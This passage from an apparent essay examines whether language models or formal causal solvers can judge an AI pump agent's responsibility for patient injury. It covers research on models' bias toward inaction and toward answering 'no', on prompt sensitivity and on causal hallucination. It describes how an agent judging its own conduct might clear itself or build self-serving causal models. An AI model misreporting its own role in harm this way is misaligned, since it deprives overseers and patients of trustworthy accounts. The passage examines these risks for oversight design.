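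The rules in HCR-Reasoner show how much predicting people's judgements can differ from finding causes. If two events happen together and each is enough for the outcome, the program compares how far each one broke a norm or was intended, and counts only the one that scores higher as a cause. In case 3, it would not count the pump agent's action as a cause whenever the nurse's dose was the worse breach. That resembles people's judgements about Alice and Zoe, but it would let an agent injure a patient as long as somebody else was behaving worse at the same moment.

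HCR-Reasoner also leaves the hardest part, judging in words whether an event was an actual cause, to the language model. Zhang and colleagues call this a weakness and recommend a formal component to make that judgement. Their experiments do not test a language model paired with a solver, or an agent that uses either one to judge its own conduct.

### A stronger preference for doing nothing

An agent that reviews its actions in words may introduce its own bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, tested GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest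 conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than the participants did.

A second study, with 490 people, found the same preference for inaction and another bias. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change those models' advice even when the physical action was the same. People did not show this tendency. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases when the researchers used more natural situations, in which people showed neither.

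Results like these need some caution, because small changes to a prompt can shift them. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and they reject earlier conclusions about models' moral views for that reason. Their finding weakens any claim that a model has a settled preference for inaction, but a verdict that depends on labels is no safer for a designer to rely on than a biased one.

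The dilemmas asked what someone should do, not what caused an injury, so they are indirect evidence about causal judgement. If the same biases affect causal judgement, a pump agent would be too lenient about its silence in case 4. Whether it clears itself might also depend on how the question is worded. When the alarm would have worked, "Did my silence cause the injury?" and "Would the patient have been injured whatever I did?" should get opposite answers, but a model biased towards "no" would answer "no" to both. A developer can easily check for this by asking the question both ways and having a person review any contradiction.

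Wording doesn't affect a solver, because it works from equations. Somebody still has to write the equations, and a language model could help. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified over 90% of the relevant events. Finding the links between events seems harder. In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues describe significant "causal hallucination", in which models report causal relations that don't exist. If a model invented a link, the solver would use it to compute the verdict, and nothing in the output would mark it as a guess.

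The agent under review should not build the causal model. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at building causal models that favour their own side in arguments about responsibility, and an agent trained to avoid findings of harm would have a similar incentive. A separate system could propose the variables and equations from the log, and a person who knows the ward could correct them before the solver runs.
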